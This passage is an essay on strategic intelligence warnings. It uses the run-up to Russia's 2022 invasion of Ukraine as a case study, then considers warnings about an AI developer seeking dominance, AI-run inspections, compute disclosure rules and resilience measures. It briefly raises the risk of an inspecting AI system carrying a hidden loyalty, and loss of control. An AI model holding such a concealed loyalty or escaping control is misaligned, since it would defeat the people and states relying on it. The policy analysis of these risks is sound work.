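By October 2021, American intelligence had told President Joe Biden that Vladimir Putin was planning a large invasion of Ukraine. William Burns, the director of the CIA, went to Moscow in early November to warn against it and came back more worried. The British reached similar conclusions. Anyone could buy satellite images of the Russian troops, but the American and British governments also had intelligence about the war plans. On 3 December, The Washington Post reported an American assessment that Russia might attack early in 2022 with up to 175,000 troops.

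In late January American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border, though a Ukrainian deputy defence minister denied it. Military exercises rarely need blood supplies, so blood near an assembled army was much better evidence of a planned attack than blood prices in London, from which the KGB had learned nothing about NATO.

Several allies still doubted that Putin would invade. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later told Le Monde that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would be monstrously costly and that Russia had other options. The French were largely right about the cost but wrong to assume it would stop Putin. Officials also remembered the false claims about Iraq's weapons, and a Russian build-up in the spring of 2021 had ended without an invasion. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was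 in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave by road.

President Volodymyr Zelensky had another reason for caution. On 28 January he complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting Ukraine's economy. He told The Washington Post that August that warning the public earlier would have cost the country $7 billion a month and helped Russia conquer it. His objection to a public alarm was reasonable, but it was weaker against cheap, quiet steps such as strengthening the defences north of Kyiv. The table applies Ikani's three dimensions to the case.

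| Government | Understanding of the threat | Communication | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | Right about the invasion, but overestimated Russia's army | Briefed allies privately, then published | Prepared sanctions and sent weapons |
| France and Germany | Mostly expected pressure, not a full invasion | Heard the warnings but did not see all the sources | Continued diplomacy, then joined the sanctions |
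| Ukraine | Took the danger seriously but doubted an attack on this scale | Heard repeated warnings, often without the underlying evidence | Put off general mobilisation, but moved aircraft and air defences shortly before the attack |

The American and British governments published an unusual amount of intelligence before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. On 22 January Britain named a Ukrainian politician whom it said Russia was considering as the head of a puppet government. On 3 February American officials said that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. On 18 February Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade, and the invasion came six days later.

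Publishing the intelligence did not prevent the war, but it made Russia's pretexts less believable and gave governments more time to agree on sanctions, which they imposed within days of the invasion. It is hard to say how much the disclosures contributed to their unity, because the invasion itself also changed minds. American officials judged Russia's intentions better than its capabilities, since they had feared that Kyiv would fall within days.

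A similar warning about an AI developer would be harder to check. Outsiders could see the Russian troops, and events settled the argument within weeks. Publishing evidence of a private plan to seek dominance might expose the only insider who knew about it, and nobody else could confirm the plan. If the developer then dropped the plan, the warning would look like a false alarm.

### Ways to rely less on guesses about intentions

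Inspections could help even if inspectors missed a good deal, because they only need to make a secret build-up too risky to be worth trying. But states will resist letting foreigners into their most important data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could instead examine the code and commands on site and report only whether anyone was building a forbidden model. Both states would first need to be confident that nobody had given the inspecting system a hidden loyalty.

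In the same volume as Mueller, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that AI is unusually hard to inspect because its civilian and military uses are often identical. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI visibly different, for example by giving it distinct hardware or watermarks that outsiders could verify. This would make armies easier to monitor but do less to expose a developer that used a civilian system to seek dominance.

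The two leading powers may have reason to agree on something like this. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is rational for each of them. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that risks such as misuse and loss of control could create the conditions for cooperation. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that AI was on the agenda for Xi Jinping's White House visit in September 2026.

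Disclosure costs less than inspection and is easier to require of companies. A regulator could make every large developer report how much computing power it uses internally, how far its best private model is ahead of its public one, and who may use that model without monitoring. Because the rule would apply to all large developers, it wouldn't imply that any one of them is under suspicion, and a benign company would have less reason to resist it than a demand aimed at it alone. The regulator could also learn from regular reports what is normal.

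Resilience is useful even if inspections and disclosure fail. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that it should be a core part of national AI strategy. A government could keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks and adopt Forethought's safeguards against coups, such as buying military AI from several suppliers. These precautions would make domination harder for a foreign state, a domestic company or a faction within the government, even if nobody knew which of them sought it. A missile shield might also protect the country, but a rival could see it as preparation for a first strike, so the best precautions are those of little use in an attack.
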